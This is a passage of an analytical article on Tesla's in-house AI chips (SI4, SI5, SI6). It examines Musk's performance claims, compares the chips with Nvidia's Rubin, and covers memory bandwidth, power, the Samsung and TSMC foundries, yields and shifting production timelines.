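That is only about 1.65 times HW3's peak, well below even the "three" in Musk's range. Memory bandwidth may explain the difference. Patel and Kostovic put SI4's at 224 gigabytes a second, about 3.3 times HW3's, and infer from the size of the increase that HW3 had trouble keeping its circuits busy. A chip that spends less time waiting for data can run a network three times as fast without having three times the peak. If Musk was describing that kind of gain, multiplying it by HW3's peak of 72 TOPS gives too high a figure.

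IT之家 gives a figure of about 500 TOPS for the two-chip computer, or 250 per chip, which is near the bottom of the journalists' range. Tesla has sold the chip since 2023 but has not published the specifications that would settle the question. Estimates for one SI4 range from about 122 to 576 TOPS, so any figure calculated as a multiple of SI4 has the same nearly fivefold uncertainty.

### Where the 40-fold figure for SI5 comes from

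Since the roadmap's 80 is Musk's 40-fold gain for SI5 doubled, its meaning depends on the meaning of the 40.

Musk gave two explanations of the figure of 40 in a single answer on the All-In podcast in 2025, according to the transcript in Speak AI's *Elon Musk on DOGE, Optimus, Starlink Smartphones, Evolving with AI*. He first said that, "to be precise", the figure was relative to SI4's worst limitation, an operation called softmax. Softmax turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one, and many modern neural networks use it constantly to set how much weight each part of their input gets. Musk said SI4 has no circuits for softmax and has to emulate it in about 40 steps, while SI5 will need only a few.

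He then explained more generally that SI5 would have eight times the "raw compute" of SI4, and that Tesla would get "another five x improvement" by fixing things in the silicon that were holding SI4 back, which multiplies out to 40 times.

These explanations describe different quantities. Going from 40 steps to three or four would cut the number of steps by a factor of 10 to 13, but only for softmax. The second explanation seems to cover the whole chip, but its fivefold gain is possible only where SI4 wastes most of its capacity. If SI4 already kept half its circuits usefully busy on some task, better use of them could at most double its speed.

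A made-up example shows how much the mix of work matters. Suppose SI4 takes 100 milliseconds to run a network, 20 of them on softmax and 80 on ordinary multiplication. If SI5 does the softmax 40 times faster and the multiplication eight times faster, the new time is

20 ÷ 40 + 80 ÷ 8 = 10.5 milliseconds,

so the network runs about 9.5 times faster overall. To gain the full 40 times, it would have to consist of nothing but softmax. Tesla hasn't published the real proportions.

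Musk gave a figure close to that one on Tesla's earnings call in October 2025. In The Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), he says twice that SI5 will be 40 times better "by some metrics", and the second time he adds, "But just to say safely, it's a 10x improvement." The summary above the transcript repeats the 40-fold claim without "by some metrics" and omits the 10-fold figure.

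The tenfold figure has also changed less than the other one. Musk used it when he first announced the chip in June 2024. After the tape-out in April 2026, he said that one SI5 had five times the computing power of two SI4s, which is again tenfold per chip, as reported in TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla’s powerful new AI5 chip*. That was a claim about computing power, whereas on the 2025 call the figure had been a cautious estimate of the overall improvement.

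The larger figure has varied between 40 and 50. The Driven's *Elon Musk says Tesla AI 5 chip design “almost done”* gave 50 before the tape-out, TechRadar gave 40 just afterwards, and EconoTimes gave "up to 50" in November 2026. One plausible reason is that Tesla's estimate of the raw gain rose from eight to ten while the fivefold factor stayed the same, since ten times five is 50. In that case, the roadmap's 80 may be based on the older estimate, because doubling 50 would give 100.

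### SI6's raw computing power

Musk's statements allow two estimates of SI6's raw computing power that leave out the fivefold factor in the 80. His 2025 figure gives SI5 eight times SI4's raw computing power, so an SI6 that doubles it would have 16 times. His 2026 figure gives SI5 ten times the computing power of one SI4, so SI6 would have 20 times. The table applies both multiples, and the roadmap's 80, to four estimates of SI4. Except for the two 80-fold figures that 快科技 published, the results are calculations from Musk's remarks, not Tesla specifications.

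| Estimate for one SI4 chip | SI6 at 16 times | SI6 at 20 times | SI6 at 80 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 TOPS (counted from its circuits) | 1,946 TOPS | 2,433 TOPS | 9,732 TOPS |
| 216 TOPS (three times HW3) | 3,456 TOPS | 4,320 TOPS | 17,280 TOPS |
| 250 TOPS (half of 500 for two chips) | 4,000 TOPS | 5,000 TOPS | 20,000 TOPS |
| 576 TOPS (eight times HW3) | 9,216 TOPS | 11,520 TOPS | 46,080 TOPS |

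The 16-fold and 20-fold columns assume that SI6 doubles SI5's raw computing power. But IT之家 reported in June that Musk expected it to double SI5's "performance", which could include further gains from better design. The columns also assume that all the figures use the same number format. If Musk compared 4-bit operations on the new chips with 8-bit operations on SI4, the like-for-like gain would be smaller.

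A leaked estimate for SI5 supports the lower multiples. In 2025 Korean industry insiders put the chip at 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS, about five times the SI4 computer, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. TrendForce's *Musk* (2025) repeated the range that November, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Elon Musk bejelentette a Tesla AI5 és AI6 chipeket* (2026) still gave it in October 2026. If SI4 delivers 216 to 576 TOPS, an eightfold gain would put SI5 at 1,728 to 4,608 TOPS, which includes the whole leaked range. A tenfold gain would put it at 2,160 to 5,760 TOPS, which includes most of the range. A 40-fold gain would mean at least 8,640 TOPS, more than three times the top of the range.

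The leak is not strong evidence, though. The later articles probably all rely on the same insiders, so they add little support, and Musk described months of further work on the design after the leak. The leaked figure also doesn't fit well with Patel and Kostovic's count of 122 TOPS for SI4. Eight to ten times that is 973 to 1,217 TOPS, about half of what the insiders reported. A change of number format could explain the difference, since chips often run 4-bit operations twice as fast as 8-bit ones, but nobody has said which format the leaked figure uses. If the leak is right and SI6 doubles SI5, SI6 would have 4,000 to 5,000 TOPS.

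### How SI6 would compare with Rubin

Rubin's headline speed of 50 petaFLOPS, for inference in a 4-bit format, is what Nvidia calls a "sparse" rating. It includes work the chip can skip when some of the numbers in the network are zeros. The "dense" ratings, which exclude skipped work, are 35 petaFLOPS for training in the same format and 17.5 petaFLOPS in 8-bit or 6-bit floating point.

Tesla's TOPS figures go back to HW3, which uses 8-bit integers, so an exact match would be Rubin's speed on 8-bit integers. That comparison would be useless because Nvidia built Rubin for floating point. Rubin reaches only 250 TOPS on 8-bit integers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, so even an SI6 with 3,456 TOPS would look about 14 times as fast. A customer who wanted 8-bit speed from a Rubin would use floating point and get 70 times as much as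 with integers.

The fairest available match is therefore Rubin's 17.5 petaFLOPS at 8 bits, or 17,500 trillion operations a second. If SI4 runs at 216 to 576 TOPS, SI6 would have 20% to 53% of Rubin's speed on the 16-fold reading and 25% to 66% on the 20-fold reading. With Patel and Kostovic's lower figure for SI4, it would have 11% and 14%, respectively. Only the 80-fold reading makes SI6 about as fast as Rubin or faster, at 99% to 263% of its speed.

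If SI6's TOPS figure counts 4-bit operations, it should be compared with Rubin's 35 petaFLOPS, and all these percentages halve. Rubin's 50-petaFLOPS rating would be the right comparison only if Tesla's figure also counted operations skipped because they involve zeros.

Chip area is another reason to doubt the 80-fold reading. That reading would require SI5 to reach 8,640 to 23,040 TOPS, or 0.5 to 1.3 times Rubin's 8-bit speed. But Tom's Hardware reported at the tape-out that SI5 takes up only about half a reticle (a reticle is the largest area that a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure). Rubin has two compute dies. If each is close to a full reticle, SI5 would have to do two to five times as much arithmetic per unit of area as Rubin. A chip made for one customer can leave out a lot, but it still needs the circuits that multiply, and Nvidia has had every reason to make those small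 too.

A comparison that doesn't use TOPS also puts SI6 behind Rubin. HardverFokusz.hu likens one SI5 to Nvidia's H100 and two SI5s to Blackwell, the generation between the H100 and Rubin, but doesn't say for which task. If the comparison holds, SI6, with twice the performance of SI5, would roughly match Blackwell. Nvidia projects that Rubin can train one type of large model with a quarter as many chips as Blackwell needs.

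Nvidia lists its Rubin systems as available now and says server makers are shipping them, while SI6 is still years from production. By the time SI6 arrives, Nvidia will presumably be selling something faster.

SI6 could still be a good chip. A robot that needs a fifth of a Rubin's compute would be better off with a chip that provides just that at low power. Musk's boldest claim against Nvidia was about efficiency. He told investors in October 2025 that SI5 might deliver two or three times the performance per watt of any other chip and ten times the performance per dollar, but he conceded that "the proof's in the pudding" because Tesla still had to make it.

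### Peak and delivered performance

How close a chip gets to its peak rating depends on the task. In his 2025 interview, Musk said he expected SI5 to have eight times the raw computing power of SI4 and roughly five times the memory bandwidth. SI5 would therefore be about five times as fast on a task where the chip mostly waits for data from its main memory, whatever its TOPS rating. It would be about eight times as fast, or ten by his later figure, on a task limited by arithmetic, and the gain on softmax might really approach 40 times.

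Software can also limit how much of a chip's performance owners get. When Tesla began putting SI4 in cars in January 2023, it had no driving software written for the new chip. The first versions made SI4 imitate HW3 and shrank the images from its sharper cameras to HW3's resolution. FSD version 13, which reached SI4 cars around the end of 2024, was the first to use all the cameras at full resolution.

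The fivefold factor describes delivered performance, so readers can't confirm it from a specification sheet. It also depends more than the rest of the claim on which test Tesla chooses. The company could pick a network that SI4 runs especially badly and accurately report a 40-fold gain that few other networks would show.

### Tests that would check the claim

The raw figure would be easy to check if Tesla published the number of multipliers in SI4 and SI6, their clock speeds, the number format, and whether the rating is dense or sparse. Anyone could then repeat WikiChip's calculation for HW3. An outside laboratory could also time a large matrix multiplication, which is close to the best case for this kind of hardware, to see how much of the peak the chip can reach.

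The most informative test of the fivefold factor would run the same driving network on one SI4 and one of the new chips, processing one input at a time as a car does, with equally accurate results. Tesla has published a similar comparison before, when it said HW3 was 21 times as fast as the computer it replaced. That figure was in camera frames per second, which measures the performance a chip actually delivers. If SI5 ran current FSD software eight to ten times as fast as a single SI4, the fivefold factor would have contributed almost nothing to the work that matters most to Tesla. A speedup of about 40 times would confirm Musk's larger figure, at least for driving.

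Comparing SI6 with Rubin requires a test that neither company controls. The best known is MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. It fixes the network, the data and the minimum accuracy, and other participants can examine the results before publication. Some of its tests send the chip one input at a time, which would suit Tesla's design. Companies can also submit power measurements along with speed.

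Nvidia also publishes results for Rubin in tokens per second per megawatt, where a token is a short piece of text. One of its test models, Kimi K2 Thinking, has about a trillion weights. At 4 bits each, they take up about 500 GB, so the model would need at least four SI6 chips with the 144 GB of memory each that the roadmap implies. Tesla's results on that model would also depend on the links between its chips, so a smaller model would give a better comparison of the chips themselves.

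Tesla doesn't have to wait for SI6 to do most of this, because it has had samples of SI5 since April 2026.

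## How are SI5 and SI6 designed, and where would the speed come from?

SI5 has a fairly plain design, with one processor die of about half a reticle and 12 packages of phone-type memory around it. Most of its extra arithmetic speed would come from smaller transistors and using more of the die for multiplication. Its memory will speed up less than its arithmetic, so memory will limit how fast it runs many networks. SI6 would ease that limit with a lot of SRAM on the die. Tesla doesn't seem to have published a data sheet for either chip, so most of this comes from Musk's remarks and a photograph he posted of SI5.

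### Smaller transistors and more multipliers

快科技 attributes the eightfold gain in SI5's raw computing power to a denser manufacturing process and more arithmetic units. TSMC's general claims for its processes give a rough idea of how much the process contributes. The company rates its 5-nanometre process at 1.8 times the logic density of its 7-nanometre one, and its 3-nanometre process at about 1.6 times the density of the 5-nanometre one:

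1.8 × 1.6 ≈ 2.9 times as many logic transistors in the same area.

This is only a guide, because Samsung makes SI4 and its processes differ from TSMC's. It still leaves a factor of nearly three unexplained. A bigger die, a faster clock, a simpler number format or a layout that gives more of its area to multipliers could each account for some of it.

TSMC also says the same two steps cut power by about 30% and then 34% at the same speed, which reduces the energy per operation to about 46% of what it was. Eight times as many operations at 46% of the energy each would need 3.7 times the power. Tesla can save some of that through better design, but SI5 will almost certainly use much more electricity than SI4.

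SI6 can gain much less from the process. TSMC says its 2-nanometre process is about 15% denser than its 3-nanometre one. If SI6 doubles SI5's performance, as Musk expects, most of the gain has to come from a larger die or a better design.

### The parts Tesla removed

On the October 2025 earnings call, Musk said Tesla had deleted SI4's "legacy GPU" and image signal processor from SI5, according to the transcript published by VectorShift. A GPU, or graphics processor, is a general-purpose parallel processor, and Musk explained that SI5 already "basically is a GPU". An image signal processor turns a camera sensor's raw readings into a clean picture by adjusting brightness and colour and removing noise. A neural network can learn to use the raw readings directly, which is presumably why Tesla thinks SI5 doesn't need an image signal processor.

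Tesla has not gone back on this. The design was finished by April 2026, and Mujtaba's *Tesla Pulls 2nm AI Chip Production Onto US Soil* reports that Tesla's head of AI hardware said that month how satisfying it had been to delete old blocks.

Removing a block frees space for multipliers and reduces the wiring, though it does not make the rest of the chip faster. Musk compared the links between blocks to highways. A designer who doesn't know how much data will pass between two blocks has to make the link very wide, and each extra block needs more links. He said the deletions let SI5 fit in half a reticle, with enough room left for the wires from the memory to the processor. Tom's Hardware pointed out that a smaller die should also improve the yield, the share of chips that work.

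Musk says the remaining parts are mainly Tesla's own accelerators, called TRIP, along with Arm processor cores for ordinary software and PCIe blocks, which connect the chip to other hardware. Any job that SI4 ran on its graphics processor now has to run on one of these parts.

### Built-in operations and simpler numbers

Softmax is slow on SI4 because it involves exponentials and a division, and a grid of multipliers can do neither directly. A dedicated softmax circuit adds speed and takes up little space on the chip, but it could go unused if Tesla's software stops using softmax.

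Simpler number formats take up less space on the die and also save time on memory, since 4-bit weights take half as long to read as 8-bit ones. They reduce accuracy, because a 4-bit number can have only 16 values, so engineers usually keep the more sensitive parts of a network at higher precision. Without knowing the formats, outsiders can't tell how much of the promised speed depends on them.

### What kind of memory, and how much

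Reports disagree about SI5's memory because journalists were guessing from a photograph. The picture, which Musk posted in April 2026, shows 12 memory packages from SK hynix. Tom's Hardware thought they were most likely GDDR6 or GDDR7 graphics memory. It assumed 32 data wires per package, or 384 in all, and calculated a bandwidth of 768 to 1,536 gigabytes a second. Coverage of the roadmap repeated that range. TweakTown identified the same packages as low-power LPDDR5X.

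SI5 and SI6 almost certainly use low-power memory (LPDDR). In early October 2026, Musk described SI5's memory as LPDDR5 and SI6's as LPDDR6, according to cnBeta's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026). SI5's capacity also rules out GDDR. The GDDR chips on current graphics cards hold 2 or 3 GB each, so 12 of them would hold at most 36 GB, while SI5 is supposed to have 96 GB. That is 8 GB per package, which is ordinary for LPDDR. It is less clear whether SI5 uses plain LPDDR5 or the faster LPDDR5X, which Mujtaba reports.

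| | SI4 | SI5 | SI6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 16 GB | 96 GB | 144 GB |
| Plan before October 2026 | 16 GB | 144 GB | 216 GB |
| Type | GDDR6 | LPDDR5 or LPDDR5X | LPDDR6 |
| Bandwidth | 224 GB/s (estimate) | 820 to 1,020 GB/s (estimate) | Unknown |

The 16 GB figure for SI4 is better supported than the roadmap coverage suggests. 刘 (2026) reports in *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消！中国车主仍在等待FSD* that Musk used it on Tesla's April 2026 earnings call as the starting point for a planned upgrade.

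On October 1, Musk announced that Tesla was cutting SI5's memory from 144 to 72 GB. A day later he raised it to 96 GB, because at 72 GB Tesla would have been the only customer for the smallest version of the memory. Tesla also cut SI6's memory from 216 to 144 GB, according to *메모리 부족에 옵티머스 '다이어트'…AI6 D램 216→144GB* (박, 2026). The roadmap's "nine times SI4" matches only the reduced figure, so the slide probably dates from October or later.

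Musk made the cuts to secure enough memory for Optimus and lower its cost. LPDDR suits a robot because it uses little power, but data centres have started buying it for the same reason, and memory makers earn more from servers. *메모리 너무 비싸"…테슬라, AI6 이어 AI4.5도 용량 25% 축소설* (박, 2026) reported in late November that Musk had also said rising memory prices have roughly doubled the cost of making SI4.

The table's bandwidth estimate for SI5 assumes LPDDR5X packages with 64 data wires each, a common width, running at 8.5 to 10.7 gigabits a second per wire. The result is four to five times SI4's estimated bandwidth, close to the "roughly five times" Musk promised in 2025. The graphics-card estimate assumed the wrong type of memory, but the lower half of its range may be about right.

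### Why bandwidth can matter more than TOPS

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If a model takes up 50 GB and the memory delivers 768 GB a second, the chip can read the whole model about 15 times a second:

768 ÷ 50 ≈ 15 tokens a second.

One user can get no more than this, whatever the chip's TOPS rating. At 8 bits per weight, the model has 50 billion weights, and each token takes about 100 billion operations. A chip with 2,000 TOPS, the low end of the leaked range for SI5, could do that arithmetic in 0.05 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes 65 milliseconds, so the multipliers would be idle more than 99.9% of the time. Doubling the TOPS would make no noticeable difference, while 4-bit weights would nearly double the speed by halving the data to read.

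A data centre can get around this by batching requests, so that reading the weights once produces 20 tokens for 20 users. A robot has only its own next action to work out, so it has nothing to batch.

Musk used a version of this argument to defend the memory cuts, saying that bandwidth limits Optimus more than capacity does and that the cuts leave bandwidth unchanged. At 768 GB a second, reading all of SI5's 96 GB would take an eighth of a second, which is already slow for a robot that has lost its balance. Extra capacity would still be useful because many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and a robot may need to keep several networks in memory and switch between them. Nobody outside Tesla can check how much the cuts will matter until the robots are in production.

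AI4.5, the interim chip for cars that Tesla reportedly cancelled, shows how serious the bandwidth limit can be. *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tesla switched the chip to LPDDR5X to save energy, then found that it could not move data fast enough. GDDR6 carries considerably more data per wire, so a chip that switches from GDDR6 to LPDDR5X needs many more wires to keep the same bandwidth. SI5 appears to have them, with perhaps 768 compared with 128 for SI4.

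Older cars have the same problem. In April 2026, Musk said HW3 can't run unsupervised FSD because it has only one-eighth of SI4's memory bandwidth. By Patel and Kostovic's estimate, it has closer to a third, but either gap would be hard to make up in software.

### SRAM in SI6

LPDDR6 will be faster than LPDDR5X, but even at its top rated speed it won't carry twice as much data over the same number of wires. If SI6 does twice as much arithmetic as SI5, it will probably have to wait for data even more often. Tesla's main answer is to put more SRAM beside the arithmetic units.

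Musk described this in a post in April 2026, but reports of it differ. Mujtaba writes of a "halving" of the TRIP accelerators dedicated to SRAM, which makes little sense as a way to speed them up. IT之家 reported in June that nearly half of the TRIP units in SI6 and its planned follow-up, AI6.5, would be paired with SRAM. Musk may instead have meant that SRAM takes up about half the area of the accelerators. SI6 has a lot of SRAM on any of these readings, and Musk expects effective bandwidth to be an "order of magnitude" higher for work that stays inside it.

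Little of the work can stay in SRAM. TSMC's 2-nanometre process fits about 38 megabits of SRAM into a square millimetre, and half a reticle is about 430 square millimetres. If SI6 is the same size as SI5 and a quarter of it is SRAM, it would hold roughly 500 MB. This is about eight times as much as HW3's two processing units hold combined, but only 1% of the 50 GB model in the example.

SRAM would therefore help most with small networks and with intermediate results, the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. A compact network that controls a robot's balance might fit entirely in SRAM, and could then run many times faster than it would from main memory. A large language model would still have to fetch nearly all its weights from the LPDDR6. If half of a task's data came from SRAM at ten times the speed, the time spent on memory would fall to 55% of what it was, so the task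 would run at most 1.8 times as fast.

Musk presents SI6 partly as a chance to add what Tesla left out of SI5. Mujtaba reports that the team made several design compromises to finish SI5 sooner, and completed it 45 days ahead of schedule. Musk has not listed them all, but the slower memory appears to be one.

### One package, and probably no HBM

The roadmap describes SI5 as a multi-chip module, and 快科技 expects SI6 to use the same approach. SI5's processor and memory sit on a shared organic substrate, a small board of resin and copper much like an ordinary circuit board. The substrate is fairly cheap, and the short wires between the processor and memory carry signals faster and use less energy than wires across a larger board.

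Each HBM stack has 1,024 data wires or more, too many for an ordinary organic substrate, so manufacturers usually put the processor and the stacks on a piece of silicon with much finer wiring. This adds cost, and HBM itself is expensive and in heavy demand from data-centre customers. 快科技 thinks Tesla is unlikely to use HBM in SI6. Musk has repeatedly named LPDDR6 as SI6's memory, which is stronger evidence. On the roadmap, only D3 has HBM.

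The choice limits how well the new chips can replace Nvidia's. The H100, the Nvidia chip often compared with SI5, has HBM that delivers 3,350 GB a second, so it could produce up to 67 tokens a second from the 50 GB model, over four times the 15 in the example. SI5 might match the H100's arithmetic speed and still be much slower for a single user of a large model.

Tesla could make up some of the difference by using several chips together. In 2025, Musk suggested putting two SI6-generation chips in a car or robot and five to twelve on a server board, as Tom's Hardware reported. Twelve chips could each hold a twelfth of a model and read their parts at the same time, although exchanging results would use up some of the time saved.

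His claims for SI6 alone are narrower. In July 2026 he called it the most powerful chip in the world for edge computing (quoted in Jin, 2026, *«Если кто-то сможет создать чип лучше, я с удовольствием пожму ему руку»*). Edge computing means running software on the device itself, so the claim doesn't cover Nvidia's largest data-centre chips.

### Power in a car, a robot and a server

The range of 250 to 800 watts that 快科技 gives for SI5 is wide, but plausible for a single design. A chip running at a lower clock speed can also use a lower voltage, and under favourable conditions its power falls with roughly the cube of the speed. Cutting power from 800 to 250 watts would then leave about 68% of the clock speed. Real chips usually lose more speed, because the voltage can only go so low and the memory needs power too.

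Musk's claim that SI5 might have two or three times the performance per watt of any other chip depends on where its power draw falls in that range. Nvidia rated its B200, a leading chip when he made the claim, at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second for 1,000 watts, or 4.5 trillion per watt. If the leaked 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS for SI5 is right, it would do 8 to 10 trillion per watt at 250 watts, about twice as many as the B200. At 800 watts it would do only about 3 trillion, fewer than the B200. The leak doesn't include a power figure, so it could fit either case.

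In a car with two chips, the range is 500 to 1,600 watts. Suppose the car uses 15 kilowatt-hours to drive 100 kilometres. At 100 kilometres an hour, the chips would add 3% to 11% to its consumption. In city traffic at 30 kilometres an hour, they would add 11% to 36%, because the same trip takes over three times as long. The upper figures would be a serious problem for a taxi that spends all day in the city. In 2025, Musk speculated about a future fleet whose parked cars would each provide a kilowatt of computing. That figure is within the range, but he prefaced it with "I don't know", so it is no guide to the specification.

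A robot has much less power to spare. The Optimus prototype that Tesla showed in 2022 had a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery. Even if the robot never moved, a single SI5 would drain it in about nine hours at 250 watts and in under three at 800 watts. The heat would also have to escape from a body the size of a person. Optimus will therefore almost certainly run SI5 near the low end of the range, where the chip is slower, unless the robot works plugged in.

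The chip is easiest to use in servers, since data centres already cool processors that use more than 800 watts. A board with twelve SI5s at full power would need about 9.6 kilowatts for the chips alone.

Tesla is studying how to adapt SI5 or SI6 for cars now that AI4.5 has apparently been cancelled, and this could require extra reliability safeguards, according to IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026). 快科技's *特斯拉自研芯片受阻？* (2026) adds that Tesla is also considering a simplified, low-power version. It would use less battery power but might give up some of the speed Musk has promised for the full chips.

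## Who will make these chips, and when?

TSMC and Samsung will both make SI5, and Tesla expects volume production in the second quarter of 2027. Samsung also has a $16.5 billion contract to make SI6 at its new plant in Taylor, Texas. Published dates for SI6 range from 2027 to 2030, and 2028 is the most plausible. Tesla and SpaceX are planning their own factory, Terafab, but neither chip seems to depend on it.

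### One design, two foundries

TSMC will make SI5 on a 3-nanometre process and Samsung on a 2-nanometre one. TeslaMagz's *Tesla completes design review for next-gen AI chips* said production would start at Samsung's Texas plant and TSMC's Arizona site. TSMC's first chips may have to come from Taiwan, because in January 2026 the company didn't expect volume production at its 3-nanometre plant in Arizona until the second half of 2027.

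Musk has said the two versions will differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently", but that Tesla's software should work identically on both, according to 3DTested's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made at both Samsung*.

Engineers begin with a logical description of what every block of the chip does at each tick of the clock. Both foundries can work from the same description. In physical design, engineers turn this description into a layout of transistors and wires, using small ready-made circuits from the foundry's library and following its spacing rules. Tesla and its suppliers have to do physical design once for each foundry. Each version also needs its own testing and its own photomasks, the patterned plates that a chipmaking machine uses to print the circuits.

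The two processes also use different transistors. In TSMC's 3-nanometre process, the gate, which switches the current on and off, covers three sides of the channel, while in Samsung's 2-nanometre process it surrounds the channel completely. The two versions will therefore probably differ in speed and power use. Tesla can hide a difference in speed by running both at a speed the slower one can reach. Apple had a similar problem in 2015, when Samsung and TSMC both made the processor for the iPhone 6s and owners began comparing battery life. Apple said battery life differed by 2% to 3% in normal use.

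The extra work gives Tesla more capacity and some protection if one foundry runs into trouble, but it takes time. *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Musk announced the tape-out on April 15, 2026, and named both manufacturers. Samsung then spent about three months fitting the design to its process. In July, according to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026), a Samsung engineer wrote on LinkedIn that the company's version had taped out and that the Taylor plant would make it, then deleted the post.

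After tape-out, the foundry makes the masks and the first wafers, which are silicon discs that each hold many chips. It cuts the wafers into engineering samples, which the customer tests before mass production begins.

The sample that Musk photographed in April has "KR 2613" printed on it. Mujtaba took this to mean that the chip taped out, meaning its design went to the factory, in the 13th week of 2026, in late March. Nam took it as the week the chip was manufactured in Korea. Nam's reading makes more sense, since a finished chip can't exist on the day it tapes out. At least one foundry must have had the design well before Musk's announcement. The "KR" doesn't prove that Samsung made the processor, because Korean companies also package dies from other countries.

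### What Samsung's contract covers

Samsung and Tesla signed the $16.5 billion SI6 contract in July 2025, and it runs to 2033. Musk called that amount a bare minimum at the time.

A rough calculation shows how many chips that could buy. Suppose a finished wafer costs $20,000, SI6 is about the same size as SI5, and 60% of the chips work. A wafer would hold about 130 chips, of which about 79 would be usable:

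$16.5 billion ÷ $20,000 × 79 ≈ 65 million chips.

At its current sales and two chips per car, Tesla would use about 23 million chips in six years. The contract therefore makes most sense if Tesla expects to sell many more cars, or to put a lot of SI6 chips in robots and data centres. However, the price, size and yield are all guesses, and a much lower yield would remove most of the surplus.

It is unclear whether TSMC will also make SI6. Musk said in November 2025 that SI6 would use the same fabs (chip factories) as SI5, but coverage of the 2026 roadmap mentions only Samsung. If Samsung is the sole supplier and the 2-nanometre process performs poorly, Tesla will have no other source for the chip.

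### Samsung's yields and the Taylor plant

The most recent figure for Samsung's 2-nanometre yield is from July 2026, when Nam reported a "market assumption" that it had passed 60%. Samsung hasn't confirmed it, and the report doesn't identify the chip. The size of the chip matters a great deal, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If the 60% was for a phone processor of about 100 square millimetres, a die of SI5's estimated 430 square millimetres would escape defects only about 11% of the time:

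0.6^4.3 ≈ 0.11.

The usable share would be higher than this, because designers include spare circuits that can replace faulty ones. Even so, a respectable yield on a phone chip would not guarantee a respectable yield on SI5.

Later reports give no new figure, but they don't describe the problem as solved. In September, *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist* (Wang, 2026) reported that yield and price were still obstacles in Samsung's talks with the phone-chip designer Qualcomm. In October, *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) tied SI5's delivery schedule to production at Taylor. In December, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) reported that Amazon and Google were considering Samsung as a manufacturer.

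Samsung expects more than twice as many 2-nanometre orders in 2026 as in 2025, according to *삼성전자 美 테일러 2공장 착공…TSMC도 가세, 파운드리 격전지로* (권, 2026). These orders are only weak evidence that Samsung has fixed its process. Customers probably wouldn't order if yields were hopeless, but many can't get enough capacity at TSMC.

Samsung's Taylor plant is about two years late. Samsung began building it in 2022 and aimed to open it in the second half of 2024. *Samsung's Texas chip plant could begin trial runs in December* (Moon, 2026) reported that trial runs could start in the middle or second half of December 2026. Samsung plans full-scale production for early 2027 and has already assigned all of the plant's capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026*.

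These reports conflict with *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026), which dates from September. Samsung was still moving equipment into the plant in late November, so any earlier production was probably limited to tests. If trial runs begin in December, Samsung will have three to six months to reach volume production of SI5 on Tesla's schedule, using a new process in a new building. TSMC will probably have to supply most of the early chips.

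Samsung has also started work on a second, larger plant at Taylor. It expects trial production there in 2029 and mass production in 2030, too late for the first SI5s but possibly useful for SI6.

### The promised dates

When Musk announced SI5 in June 2024, he said it would be in cars in about 18 months, around the end of 2025. By March 2026, Tesla had moved SI5's volume production to mid-2027. Electrek's *Tesla and SpaceX announce $25B ‘Terafab’ chip factory* reported that SI6 had slipped by about six months because Samsung's 2-nanometre production was late. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk’s AI Hardware Push* gave December 2026 as the target for SI6's tape-out.

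| Date given | Source of the date | SI5 | SI6 | First use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Musk | In cars around the end of 2025 | No date | Cars |
| November 2025 | Musk | Samples and perhaps a few units in 2026; high volume in 2027 | Volume production by mid-2028 | Not stated |
| March 2026 | Electrek and Outlook Business | Small batches in 2026; volume production in mid-2027 | Tape-out in December 2026 | Not stated |
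| April 2026 | Musk | Tape-out announced and sample shown | In development | Not stated |
| June 2026 | IT之家 | Volume production in the second half of 2027 | Production in the second half of 2028 | Optimus and training clusters, then cars |
| July 2026 | Samsung engineer | Tape-out of Samsung's version | No date | Not stated |
| November 2026 | Moon | No date | Production in the second half of 2027 | Not stated |
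| November 2026 | 快科技 | No date | Launch in 2029 or 2030 | Not stated |
| December 2026 | Musk | Volume production in the second quarter of 2027 | No date | Optimus |

None of these dates comes with a number of chips, so Tesla could claim "volume production" of SI5 with a fairly modest output.

The dates for SI6 differ partly because journalists calculated some of them. IT之家 got the second half of 2028 by adding nine months, Musk's target for the development cycle, to its SI5 date of the second half of 2027. But nine months after July to December 2027 is April to September 2028, so SI6 would arrive in the second half of 2028 only if SI5 started late in 2027. With Musk's newer date for SI5, the same method gives the first quarter of 2028.

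快科技 offers no evidence for its date of 2029 or 2030, but uses it to suggest which later versions of Samsung's 2-nanometre process Tesla might choose, including one for cars. The date could be an estimate of when SI6 will reach products rather than when Samsung will start making it.

Moon's date is probably too early, and he may have been repeating an older plan. SI5 should take about 12 to 14 months from tape-out to volume production. If SI6 taped out in December 2026 and took as long, volume production would begin between December 2027 and February 2028. Expecting production to start during 2028 leaves some room for delays, although a late tape-out or poor yields could push it into 2029.

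### Can Tesla design a chip every nine months?

Tesla's past chips came out much further apart. SI4 reached cars 46 months after HW3, and if SI5 enters volume production on time, the next gap will be at least 51 months.

Musk's target is more realistic if it means finishing a design every nine months, with work on several chips overlapping. Tesla was already working on SI6 in November 2025, five months before it announced SI5's tape-out. Nine months after that announcement is mid-January 2027, so a December tape-out for SI6 would meet the target. No one seems to have reported an SI6 tape-out by early December. TeslaMagz reported that Musk was counting on AI tools to speed up design.

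Success with SI6 wouldn't show that Tesla can keep up the pace. In remarks quoted by Tesla North, Musk said the next chip, "AI7", will be "more adventurous" and need different fabs. Faster design also doesn't shorten the year or so that the foundries need after tape-out.

### Which products come first

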